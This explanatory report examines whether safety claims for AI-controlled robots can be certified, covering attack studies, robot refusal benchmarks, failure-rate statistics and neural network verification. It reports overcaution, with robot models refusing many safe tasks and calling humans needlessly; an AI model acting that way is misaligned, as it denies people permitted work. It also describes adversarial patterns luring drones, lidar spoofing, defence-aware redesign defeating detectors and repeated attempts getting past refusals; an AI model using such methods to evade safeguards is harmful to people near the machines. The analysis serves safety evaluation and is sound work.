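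The low headline figure of 6.67% also needs careful reading, because the road tests covered only attempts to hide signs. Memory makes hiding signs harder but faking them easier, so the figure is no evidence that the cars would ignore a fake stop sign in fast traffic. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and the researchers judged success by the sign display, not by whether the car braked. Three drives are also very few, since no successes in three attempts is, taken alone, compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that each drive gave the system several chances to see the sign and that the outcome never varied between repeats, but this doesn't extend to rain or dusk.

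Consumer drones provide a second comparison between research models and products. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person by camera, and printed umbrellas with patterns that make the drone come closer than it should. When they had full knowledge of the tracking network, their strongest design brought the drone to within half a metre from all seven starting distances, on both networks they tested. For safety, a person carried the drone in these runs, moving it forward for as long as its tracking software would have advanced.

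The patterns transferred badly between research networks. On the study's measure, the strongest design scored 54% against the network it was made for and 4% against the others. A cruder pattern shaped like a human figure scored 13%. Yet the researchers also captured or crashed three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without seeing the inner workings of their software. These demonstrations don't establish a success rate, but they show that poor transfer in the laboratory is weak evidence that a product is safe.

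Xie and colleagues also measured how well a defence works when the attacker knows about it. One published detector caught 61% of their original attacks, but only 3% after they redesigned the patterns with it in mind. A certificate that quoted the 61% figure would have applied only to attackers who didn't know about the detector.

### Interference with lidar

Because a lidar times its own laser pulses, light from another laser can corrupt its reading before any network processes it. Until recently, researchers had shown this only at close range and at walking pace or below. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also for NDSS 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested it on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. Roadside equipment interfered with the lidar as the car approached a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed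 the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance excluding reaction time. Without interference, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 m.

The results are less clear for a newer lidar that checks whether returning pulses are its own. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 m but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 m, which Sato and colleagues attribute to gaps in their equipment's reception. But at 20 to 30 m the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so the 50% success rate shows no measurable effect of the interference. Missing the pedestrian that often without an attack is a separate worry about the detector. Beyond 50 m the interference had a clear effect, reducing detection from 100% to zero.

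Sato and colleagues then tested a small research vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car it would have stopped for without the interference. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there and remained stopped for as long as the interference lasted. A forced stop can itself be dangerous.

No test combined the high speed with the driving software. In the fast runs, the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the researchers recorded only the lidar and detector output, not how a self-driving car would have responded. They tested no commercial robotaxi and acknowledge that operators may have their own countermeasures. Other sensors could also make a large difference. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, links hidden obstacles to a collision if lidar dominates the combined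 sensor data. There is strong evidence that lidar can be fooled at speed, but much weaker evidence on how often a well-equipped vehicle would crash as a result.

Interference can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in all three positioning algorithms tested. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* to places with many distinctive features, including indoor spaces, where earlier versions often failed. They also found that motion sensors inside the vehicle, which no outside laser can reach, could detect the false position. An error of four metres could place the warehouse robot in the wrong aisle, so a claim that it drives itself only in approved aisles is no more reliable than its position estimate.

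### When the target is the safety system

All of these experiments target perception or the policy. An attacker with access to software might prefer to target the safeguard meant to stop the machine when the controller makes a mistake. Attackers did this in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, though the plant had no learned controller.

The plant had a separate system of Schneider Electric safety controllers to start an emergency shutdown when conditions became dangerous. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), intruders reached these controllers through the plant's networks and installed malware, now known as Triton, in June and again in August. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes Triton's purpose as letting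 the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. The department charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. The charges are allegations, but the US government has publicly attributed the malware to the institute.

Mistakes in the malware caused a fault that the safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically shut down twice. The FBI says this prevented the attack from reaching its full capabilities, which could have included loss of life. The investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The protective system brought the plant to a safe state, but partly because the attackers who had taken control of that system made errors.

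An integrity level would not have captured this, because its failure rates describe only unintended faults. An intruder who can rewrite the controller decides how likely it is to fail. The FBI therefore mainly advises restricting access, by keeping safety systems on isolated networks, locking the controllers in cabinets, and auditing the physical keys that allow reprogramming. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be a speed-limiting circuit with no connection to the network that delivers policy updates.

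## Can a refusal rate be certified?

A refusal rate is the easiest of the five claims to check. A tester needs a list of harmful instructions, access to the model that takes the robot's orders, and a judge to decide what counts as a refusal. For the warehouse robot, the list might contain 500 instructions such as "drive into the man by the loading bay". The tester sends them to the model one at a time, and the judge marks each reply. If the model refuses 495 of them, its refusal rate is 99%. The judge can be a person or, to save time, another AI model.

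A certifier has good reasons to want a refusal rate. The robot doesn't have to move, so the test endangers nobody and may take only an afternoon. Another laboratory can repeat it with the same list of instructions, and buyers can compare the results for different products. The result is also precise as a record of what happened in the test, such as that the model refused 495 of 500 instructions. But that 99% is misleading when read as a forecast of what the robot will do in a warehouse.

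### What current models score

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced one of the earlier tests for robots. The test gave models a situation and an instruction, asked whether the instruction was undesirable, and compared their answers with human labels. The best set-up, which put written rules in the model's prompt, matched the human labels 84.3% of the time.

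The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, draws its scenarios from US hospital records of injuries. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of September 2025 picked out the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. This success evidently did not carry over to another part of the test, which showed models a picture, stated a physical limit such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit.

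Scores on tests of this kind have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports from Google's charts that the model scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for the previous version, and 93.0% for noticing people within a metre, up from 51.1%. But if the warehouse robot relied on the model to notice people, and somebody came that close ten times an hour, a 7% miss rate would mean one missed person about every hour and a half. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

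*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test. It gave 16 models 1,632 tasks, each with an instruction and either one image or a short series of images. The model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with stated precautions. Given a series of images, it could also try to recover from a failure or call a human. A response counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right option, identified the risk and proposed a workable next action. Some of the single-image results are below, where "held back" means any choice other than going ahead.

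| Model | Went ahead when it should have refused | Held back on a safe task | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% | 41.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.0% | 82.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 24.8% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-3B | 0.4% | 96.2% | 5.3% |

A certifier who looked only at harmful instructions would rank RoboBrain2.0-3B equal to GPT-6 Astra, but the smaller model also refused nearly every safe task and got only one response in twenty fully right. Any model can achieve a perfect refusal rate on harmful instructions by refusing everything, so that rate means little without the refusal rate on safe ones. Excessive caution may also weaken safety in practice, because staff whose reasonable requests keep failing will learn to reword them until the robot carries them out, much as an attacker would.

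A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In the tasks with a series of images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose to refuse in about 80% of the cases that called for it. In the rest it picked another option, but it never simply went ahead. Its refusal rate is therefore about 80% if the certificate counts only the cases where it chose to refuse, and 100% if it counts every case where it did not simply go ahead.

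The judge is another source of error. Cui and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the explanations and proposed actions, after checking it against two human experts. It agreed with the experts about 93% of the time and passed roughly one in twenty of the replies they had rejected. That is accurate enough to easily distinguish a model that scores 56% from one that scores 24%, but not to reliably distinguish 99% from 98%, because the judge's mistakes would outnumber the model's.

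### Harmless words in the wrong place

A list of openly harmful instructions leaves out orders that are dangerous only because of the robot's surroundings. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem by giving two instructions for the same picture. One picture shows a living room with a candle, a lighter, and curtains at the window. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. Neither instruction sounds dangerous and the room looks ordinary, so a model can get both right only by working out what each action would do in that room.

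The benchmark has 1,512 such pairs. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison flagged 30.1% of the hazardous instructions and approved 88.1% of the safe ones. They judged both instructions correctly in only 24.1% of pairs, and in 70% they gave both the same verdict, mostly approval. In about 78% of the missed hazards, the model's explanation left out the crucial detail, which in the example would be the curtains. Most of the pictures are computer-generated, but the models also failed about half of a smaller set of pairs based on real photographs.

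Those models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this. In EmbodiSafety, where the most common correct response is to go ahead with precautions, Claude Opus 5.5 went straight ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for some restraint. But this came with the overcaution shown in the table, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement reflects a better understanding of the scene.

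Training can raise the scores substantially. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of their benchmark and tested it on the rest. One method raised the share of hazards it caught from 51% to 99%, but the share of safe instructions it approved fell from 56% to 26%. With their own method, the model caught 97% of hazards and approved 94% of safe instructions. This is a real improvement on unseen examples, but the same procedure produced the training and test examples. A manufacturer who knows which test set the certificate will be based on can train for it in the same way, and the certifier won't know how far the improvement extends beyond that test set.

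In the warehouse, "leave the pallet at the end of aisle six" is usually a harmless order, but it is dangerous if people come out of a stairwell there. Any order could be given under any arrangement of people and goods, so no list of instructions will cover more than a small fraction of the combinations.

### Policies that cannot refuse

Many robots use one model to handle conversation and plan the task, and a separate motion policy, often called a vision-language-action model, to turn images and short instructions into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes one such policy, which runs on the robot itself, and lists actions as its only output. A policy like this could stay still in response to a dangerous order, but a tester would have trouble telling whether it had detected the danger or failed to interpret the order.

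The usual training also does not teach motion policies to hold back. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), which proposes a remedy, existing training optimises only task performance and has no mechanism to enforce safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends connecting the motion policy to a reasoning model that makes judgements about meaning, and to low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

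In that arrangement, the refusal rate describes only the reasoning model. It doesn't cover an order that reaches the motion policy by another route, or a harmless order that the policy carries out badly. Google has started to test the connection between the two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when uncertain. This is closer to what a certifier needs, but it still doesn't test the movement itself.

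### When stopping causes harm

A robot that stops or declines to act may block an exit or a forklift lane, or fail to prevent an accident that nothing else in the room could have prevented.

A count of refusals gives a model no credit for acting to prevent harm. ASIMOV-2.0 showed models short generated videos in which somebody is about to get hurt, and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer described, came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. The paper also includes written scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from a grandmother's case, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once.

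Cui and colleagues tested what models do after something has gone wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 called a human in 22.2% of the cases that the robot could have fixed by itself, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B carried on alone in 84.9% of the cases that needed a human. When the researchers trained a smaller model on safety examples, it stopped accepting harmful tasks in this part of the test, but its share of unnecessary calls for help rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. Whether an unnecessary call matters depends on the site. It is a nuisance on a day shift, but at three in the morning the robot may wait in the aisle for hours.

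### The rule of three

Even if a better benchmark solved all these problems and a model passed every item, the certifier would still have to decide what failure rate the result supports. The same question arises for any measured rate, including collisions per hour.

Let p be the probability of failure on each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

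(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a model has to refuse 300 harmful instructions in a row to support a claim, at 95% confidence, that its true refusal rate is at least 99%. Five failures in 500 don't support that claim, even though the measured rate is exactly 99%, because a model with a true failure rate of 2.1% would fail five times or fewer in about one such test in twenty. That result supports a claim of at least 97.9%.

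The rule also applies to the best scores above. The published percentages in EmbodiSafety imply that about 79 of the tasks with a series of images called for refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead with none of them, which is compatible with a true rate of going ahead of nearly 4%.

For a machine in continuous use, the calculation uses hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. A claim of at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. One robot would take 34,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and retraining the policy during that time would cast doubt on the hours already collected. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

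Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the point famous for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people, as opposed to no worse, takes billions of miles. The same arithmetic applies to the crash statistics that companies offer when they seek approval.

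In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had argued more generally that nobody can measure failure rates as low as those required of life-critical software by running it and counting failures, because the test would take far too long. They found that two alternatives also require too much testing. One uses models that extrapolate from the rate at which debugging removes faults. The other is to run several separately written versions and take a vote, which would give a very low failure rate if the versions failed independently. But independence is itself an assumption about extremely rare events, so checking it requires the same long test.

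### Can developers avoid the long test?

Safe systems may still be possible to build. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety, and they called for other methods, including simulation and accelerated testing.

Simulation can supply test hours quickly. A thousand simulated warehouses running at a hundred times normal speed would produce 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. However, those hours support a claim only about the simulated warehouse. If the simulator omits something that causes a failure once in a million real hours, such as a strip of peeling floor tape that looks like a kerb, the simulated robot will never encounter it, however long the test runs. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the mismatch between simulator and warehouse almost certainly matters more than the number of hours.

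Accelerated testing concentrates on situations where failures are likely. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a rack directly in front of the robot once in 10,000 hours. The developer can stage this 3,000 times with a dummy. If the robot always stops, the rule of three puts its failure rate in that situation below 1 in 1,000, and the rate of such collisions below

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

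Ordinary operation would have needed 30 million hours to show the same thing. Staging the situations saves so much time that it is hard to see how anyone could test a learned controller responsibly without it. The result depends on a sound estimate of how often people step out. It also covers only the situations that somebody thought to stage, so it leaves out the unknown hazardous scenarios that SOTIF addresses.

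A developer may also object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the test, such as the record of an earlier version or the quality of the engineering. Bayesian statistics can include this prior evidence. Suppose that, before testing, the certifier's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean m. After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound becomes

3 / (t + 1/m).

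If the certifier already expects a failure rate of m per hour, the prior evidence counts as 1/m failure-free hours. An expected rate of 10⁻⁸ counts as 10⁸ hours, which shortens the remaining test from 3 × 10⁸ hours to 2 × 10⁸. The remaining test would be practical only if the certifier were nearly convinced before it began. Prior evidence is therefore very useful for modest claims but can't do much for extreme ones, unless it comes from something stronger than a track record, such as a proof.

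Requiring less reliability from the learned component is more promising. In the blind-corner example, the component could make up to 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, a rate that testing can verify.

### An attacker can try again

The pattern taped up at the blind corner showed that a measured rate may not hold when an attacker chooses the input, and an attacker can also keep trying.

Take a model that really does refuse 99% of harmful instructions. If each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

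1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A model that refuses 99% of the time has a 95% chance of failing to refuse at least once in 300 attempts. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, which an attacker could type in perhaps an hour, the model would have to refuse 99.99% of the time. By the rule of three, a certifier would need 30,000 consecutive refusals to support that claim.

The attempts are not really independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. If a model always gives the same reply to the same words, repeating one sentence 100 times amounts to one attempt, and the chance of success stays at 1%. Harmful goals may also differ in difficulty. If half of them never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the model's certified score is still an average refusal rate of 99%. Against this model, an attacker who picks a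 goal at random and tries it 100 times succeeds with probability 43%, well below the 63% for independent attempts, while an attacker who knows which goals can succeed does so with probability 87%.

Real attackers also learn from the replies. A refusal may show which word triggered it, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed, and the figure of 63% is then an underestimate. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues note that such attacks have already worked on commercial robots. The refusal rate on the original test set may hardly change even after a successful wording has spread.

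The rule of three still holds, but some instructions may fail even if 30,000 trials produce no failures. Those instructions probably make up less than 0.01% of the ones the tester would draw.

The operator can limit the number of attempts. If the robot refuses 99% of harmful requests, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the robot stops taking orders from that user after three refusals and alerts a supervisor, the chance falls to about 3%. A certifier can check this lockout far more easily than the refusal rate. The lockout gives less protection against somebody who has already found a wording that works by practising on a copy of the same model.

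### Claims a refusal rate can support

A refusal rate is most useful when the people giving harmful orders aren't trying very hard to get them accepted. Suppose staff give the fleet 2,000 orders a day and one in a thousand is harmful, through carelessness or a bad joke. Without refusals, the robots would accept two harmful orders a day, compared with about one every 25 days at a refusal rate of 98%. A developer can include this fifty-fold reduction in a risk estimate as long as the test instructions resemble what staff actually say.

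A certificate could truthfully state that a named version of the model refused 495 of 500 harmful instructions and carried out 480 of 500 matched safe ones, and identify the test set, the judge and the date. Keeping part of the test set secret would make it harder to train a model specifically to pass. The test is practical to repeat after each retraining, and a sudden drop between versions would be a good reason to hold back an update.

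A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. The version of Gemini Robotics ER that Google replaced in July 2026 followed safety instructions 47.2% of the time in Google's own test. A certifier would not need 275 million miles of testing, or an attacker trying to break the model, to reject a robot that depended on it.

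## Can the neural network itself be proved safe?

Verification software can prove useful claims about small controllers whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. For large networks that work from camera images, the proofs mostly cover image changes far smaller than those a physical attacker can make. Still, a proof holds for every input in a stated set, including the one an attacker would choose from that set, which is a guarantee that a measured refusal rate can't provide.

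Proving that a network is safe is usually called robustness verification. An engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a condition on the output, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's output π(x) meets the condition for every x in X. X often contains all inputs close to a recorded one, but it can also be a whole operating range.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network helps the warehouse robot keep to the middle of an aisle. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are the distances in metres to the racks on the left and right, and its output u sets how sharply the robot turns:

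u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The sensors report 1.0 m and 0.5 m, so u is 0.5. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, and the engineer wants to prove that u is at most 1.15 despite these errors.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value at every step. Here x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. So x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and x₂ − x₁ between −1.1 and 0.1. After the ReLUs, the first term is at most 1.1 and the second at most 0.1, so u ≤ 1.2. That bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1.1, and interval arithmetic overestimates it because it bounds the two terms separately, even though they can't both be positive.

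Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves this. If the difference is positive or zero, the second term is zero and u ≤ 1.1. If it is negative, the first term is zero and u ≤ 0.1. These cases cover every input, so u never exceeds 1.1 and the claim holds.

Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's values layer by layer. Branch and bound also splits the problem into cases. The verifier discards each case whose bounds prove the claim and splits the rest again, while also searching for a counterexample, an input that breaks the claim. With enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample. But each ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

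Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. The leading tools enclose each ReLU between straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the relationship between neurons. In the example, with d = x₁ − x₂, adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives

u ≤ (d + 0.22) / 1.2.

At the largest possible d, 1.1, the right-hand side is exactly 1.1, so linear bounds prove the claim without a split. The bounds are looser elsewhere: at d = 0, they allow u to reach 0.18 when its true value is 0. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates from layer to layer until the verifier has to split.

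### Guarantees from random samples

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, doesn't look inside the network. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ, and the winning answer comes up with probability p, above one half. Then that answer provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

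R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the vote can't flip.

Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee is probabilistic. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives p ≥ 0.99 at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this bound gives an R of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

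The method works on networks of any size, but the guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, so a robot that makes twenty decisions a second would have to run its network 6,000 times a second. The radius is also tiny for an image. Turning one white pixel black changes each of its three colour values by 1, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

### From collision avoidance to camera images

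The best-known test case for exact verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Because these inputs have a physical meaning, engineers could write requirements directly in terms of them. For example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

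Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten such requirements in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex. Some checks took days and some never finished. By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 combinations of network and requirement within 116 seconds each, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools proved that the requirement held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

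VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The competition has since grown to eleven teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results are below.

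| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising objects after a small camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs with small transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
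| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The transformer problems let every pixel change, and their designers had removed the easy ones. The traffic sign results are the most worrying for a certifier, because no tool proved any of those 45 claims and most of them were false.

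Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network becomes less accurate if the proofs must cover larger changes to its input. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 84% of test images correctly, and 66% both correctly and with a proof that the answer was stable. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57% correctly, and 35% with a proof. Proving that the second network's answers are stable has limited value because 43% of them are wrong.

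### Is the verifier itself correct?

A bug in the verifier can produce a false proof. Six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave more than one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came fourth on points, gave 94, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems with no such answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

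Those counts include only the errors that the organisers could detect, and they can refute a reported proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a faulty tool could have achieved the same score because the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

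Rounding adds another uncertainty. Many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, but a real processor rounds every result, so a property proved by a very small margin may fail on the robot. The organisers handled this by checking all counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. A certificate should likewise name the software and processor, or leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

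A better solution is for the verifier to write its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. A certifier would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues cite research on such proofs and describe making them compulsory in the competition as a longer-term goal.

### From one decision to the whole loop

A limit on one command doesn't show that the robot will miss the rack, because every command changes what the sensors measure next. A closed-loop proof therefore combines the network with a model of the machine. Let R₀ be the set of states in which the robot may start. The verifier computes a set R₁ that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then R₂ from R₁, and so on:

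Rₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ Rₖ }

Here π is the controller and f is the model of how the machine moves. The sets of possible states at each step are called reachable sets, and if none of them up to step N contains a collision, the robot is safe for N steps. Because the bounds are never perfect, each computed set is a little too large. If every step makes the set 2% wider than it should be, after 100 steps, or five seconds of the warehouse robot's loop, it is about seven times as wide as it should be. It may then overlap a rack that the robot would never touch.

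This is why closed-loop proofs are limited to much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison in which four tools attempted 12 control problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. All four tools proved that a car with a 100-neuron cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to slow down. Each took about three seconds of computing or less.

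A drone with 12 state variables and a 192-neuron controller was harder to verify. One tool proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height, while another took almost an hour and had to divide the starting region into 1,024 pieces. A third tool succeeded only after the starting region was shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each direction. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem with a 512-neuron controller and a speed limit that depends on distance, although simulations suggested that the controller was safe.

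One of the problems is a closed-loop system, related to ACAS Xu, for vertical manoeuvres. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and descends towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. When the initial descent rate was 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved the advisories safe under both pilot responses considered. At 22.5 feet per second, the advisories were safe if the pilot accelerated by the middle amount allowed and unsafe if the pilot chose the worst amount allowed. At 25.5 feet per second and above, they were unsafe under both responses. A certificate for these networks would therefore have to state how quickly the aircraft may be descending and how the pilot is assumed to respond.

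The way a model represents the controller's timing also affects the result. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation.

The largest physical controller with a proof, among those whose size the two 2026 reports give, is the taxiway controller in the table, which has 203,000 parameters. Its proofs cover single decisions, showing that the steering command stays within a stated margin of a simpler formula's output. The largest controller in the closed-loop comparison, by number of neurons, has 500 and parks a simple model of a car at a target within ten seconds. OpenVLA, one of the robot policies that printed patterns disrupted, has about 7 billion parameters, more than 30,000 times as many as the taxiway controller.

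### Proofs without a time limit

Reachable sets usually cover a few seconds, but a barrier certificate can cover an unlimited period. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give its conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · ẋ + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

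The term ∇B(x) · ẋ is the rate at which B changes as the machine moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The last condition lets B fall while it is large but stops it from falling below zero, so the machine never leaves the region where B is at least zero, which is a safe set.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a rack at distance x and must never come closer than 0.5 m. Take B(x) = x − 0.5 and α(B) = B. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the last condition becomes

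v ≤ x − 0.5.

The policy may command at most 1 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, and at most 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. If a verifier proves that the network respects the speed limit at every distance, the robot never gets too close, however long it runs. This reduces a claim about the whole approach to a claim about single decisions. This simple version assumes that the motors respond instantly.

For more complicated machines, engineers often can't write down a suitable B, so they train a second network to serve as B. A verifier checks the conditions and returns counterexamples for further training. Engineers can train and check Lyapunov functions in the same way. Such a function is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and falls as the machine moves, which shows that the machine settles at the target. Two tools at VNN-COMP 2026 settled all 80 problems about a Lyapunov function for a simplified drone,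 with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the problems replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them, so the proofs don't cover the approximation error.

Checking a learned certificate over all possible states can take too long. Henzinger and colleagues tested barrier networks for a satellite approaching another. The full check took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons, but it had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of sixteen. Their alternative, published in July 2025, checks the conditions during operation, and only for states the satellite could reach soon. A simple check with 100 grid points in each of six dimensions would cover 10¹² points for the full space, while a single path might need only 100.

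The runtime check looked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions. It also showed a fault in the certificate that had timed out. It found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs with a four-second horizon and in 164 with a 20-second horizon.

A certifier would need more than that average, because the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time. The method also depends on an accurate model of the satellite, known limits on its thrust, and a backup that can take over after a warning. At every step, it can give the operator a proof about the next few seconds, even when nobody can verify the certificate in advance.

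### The wrong set of images

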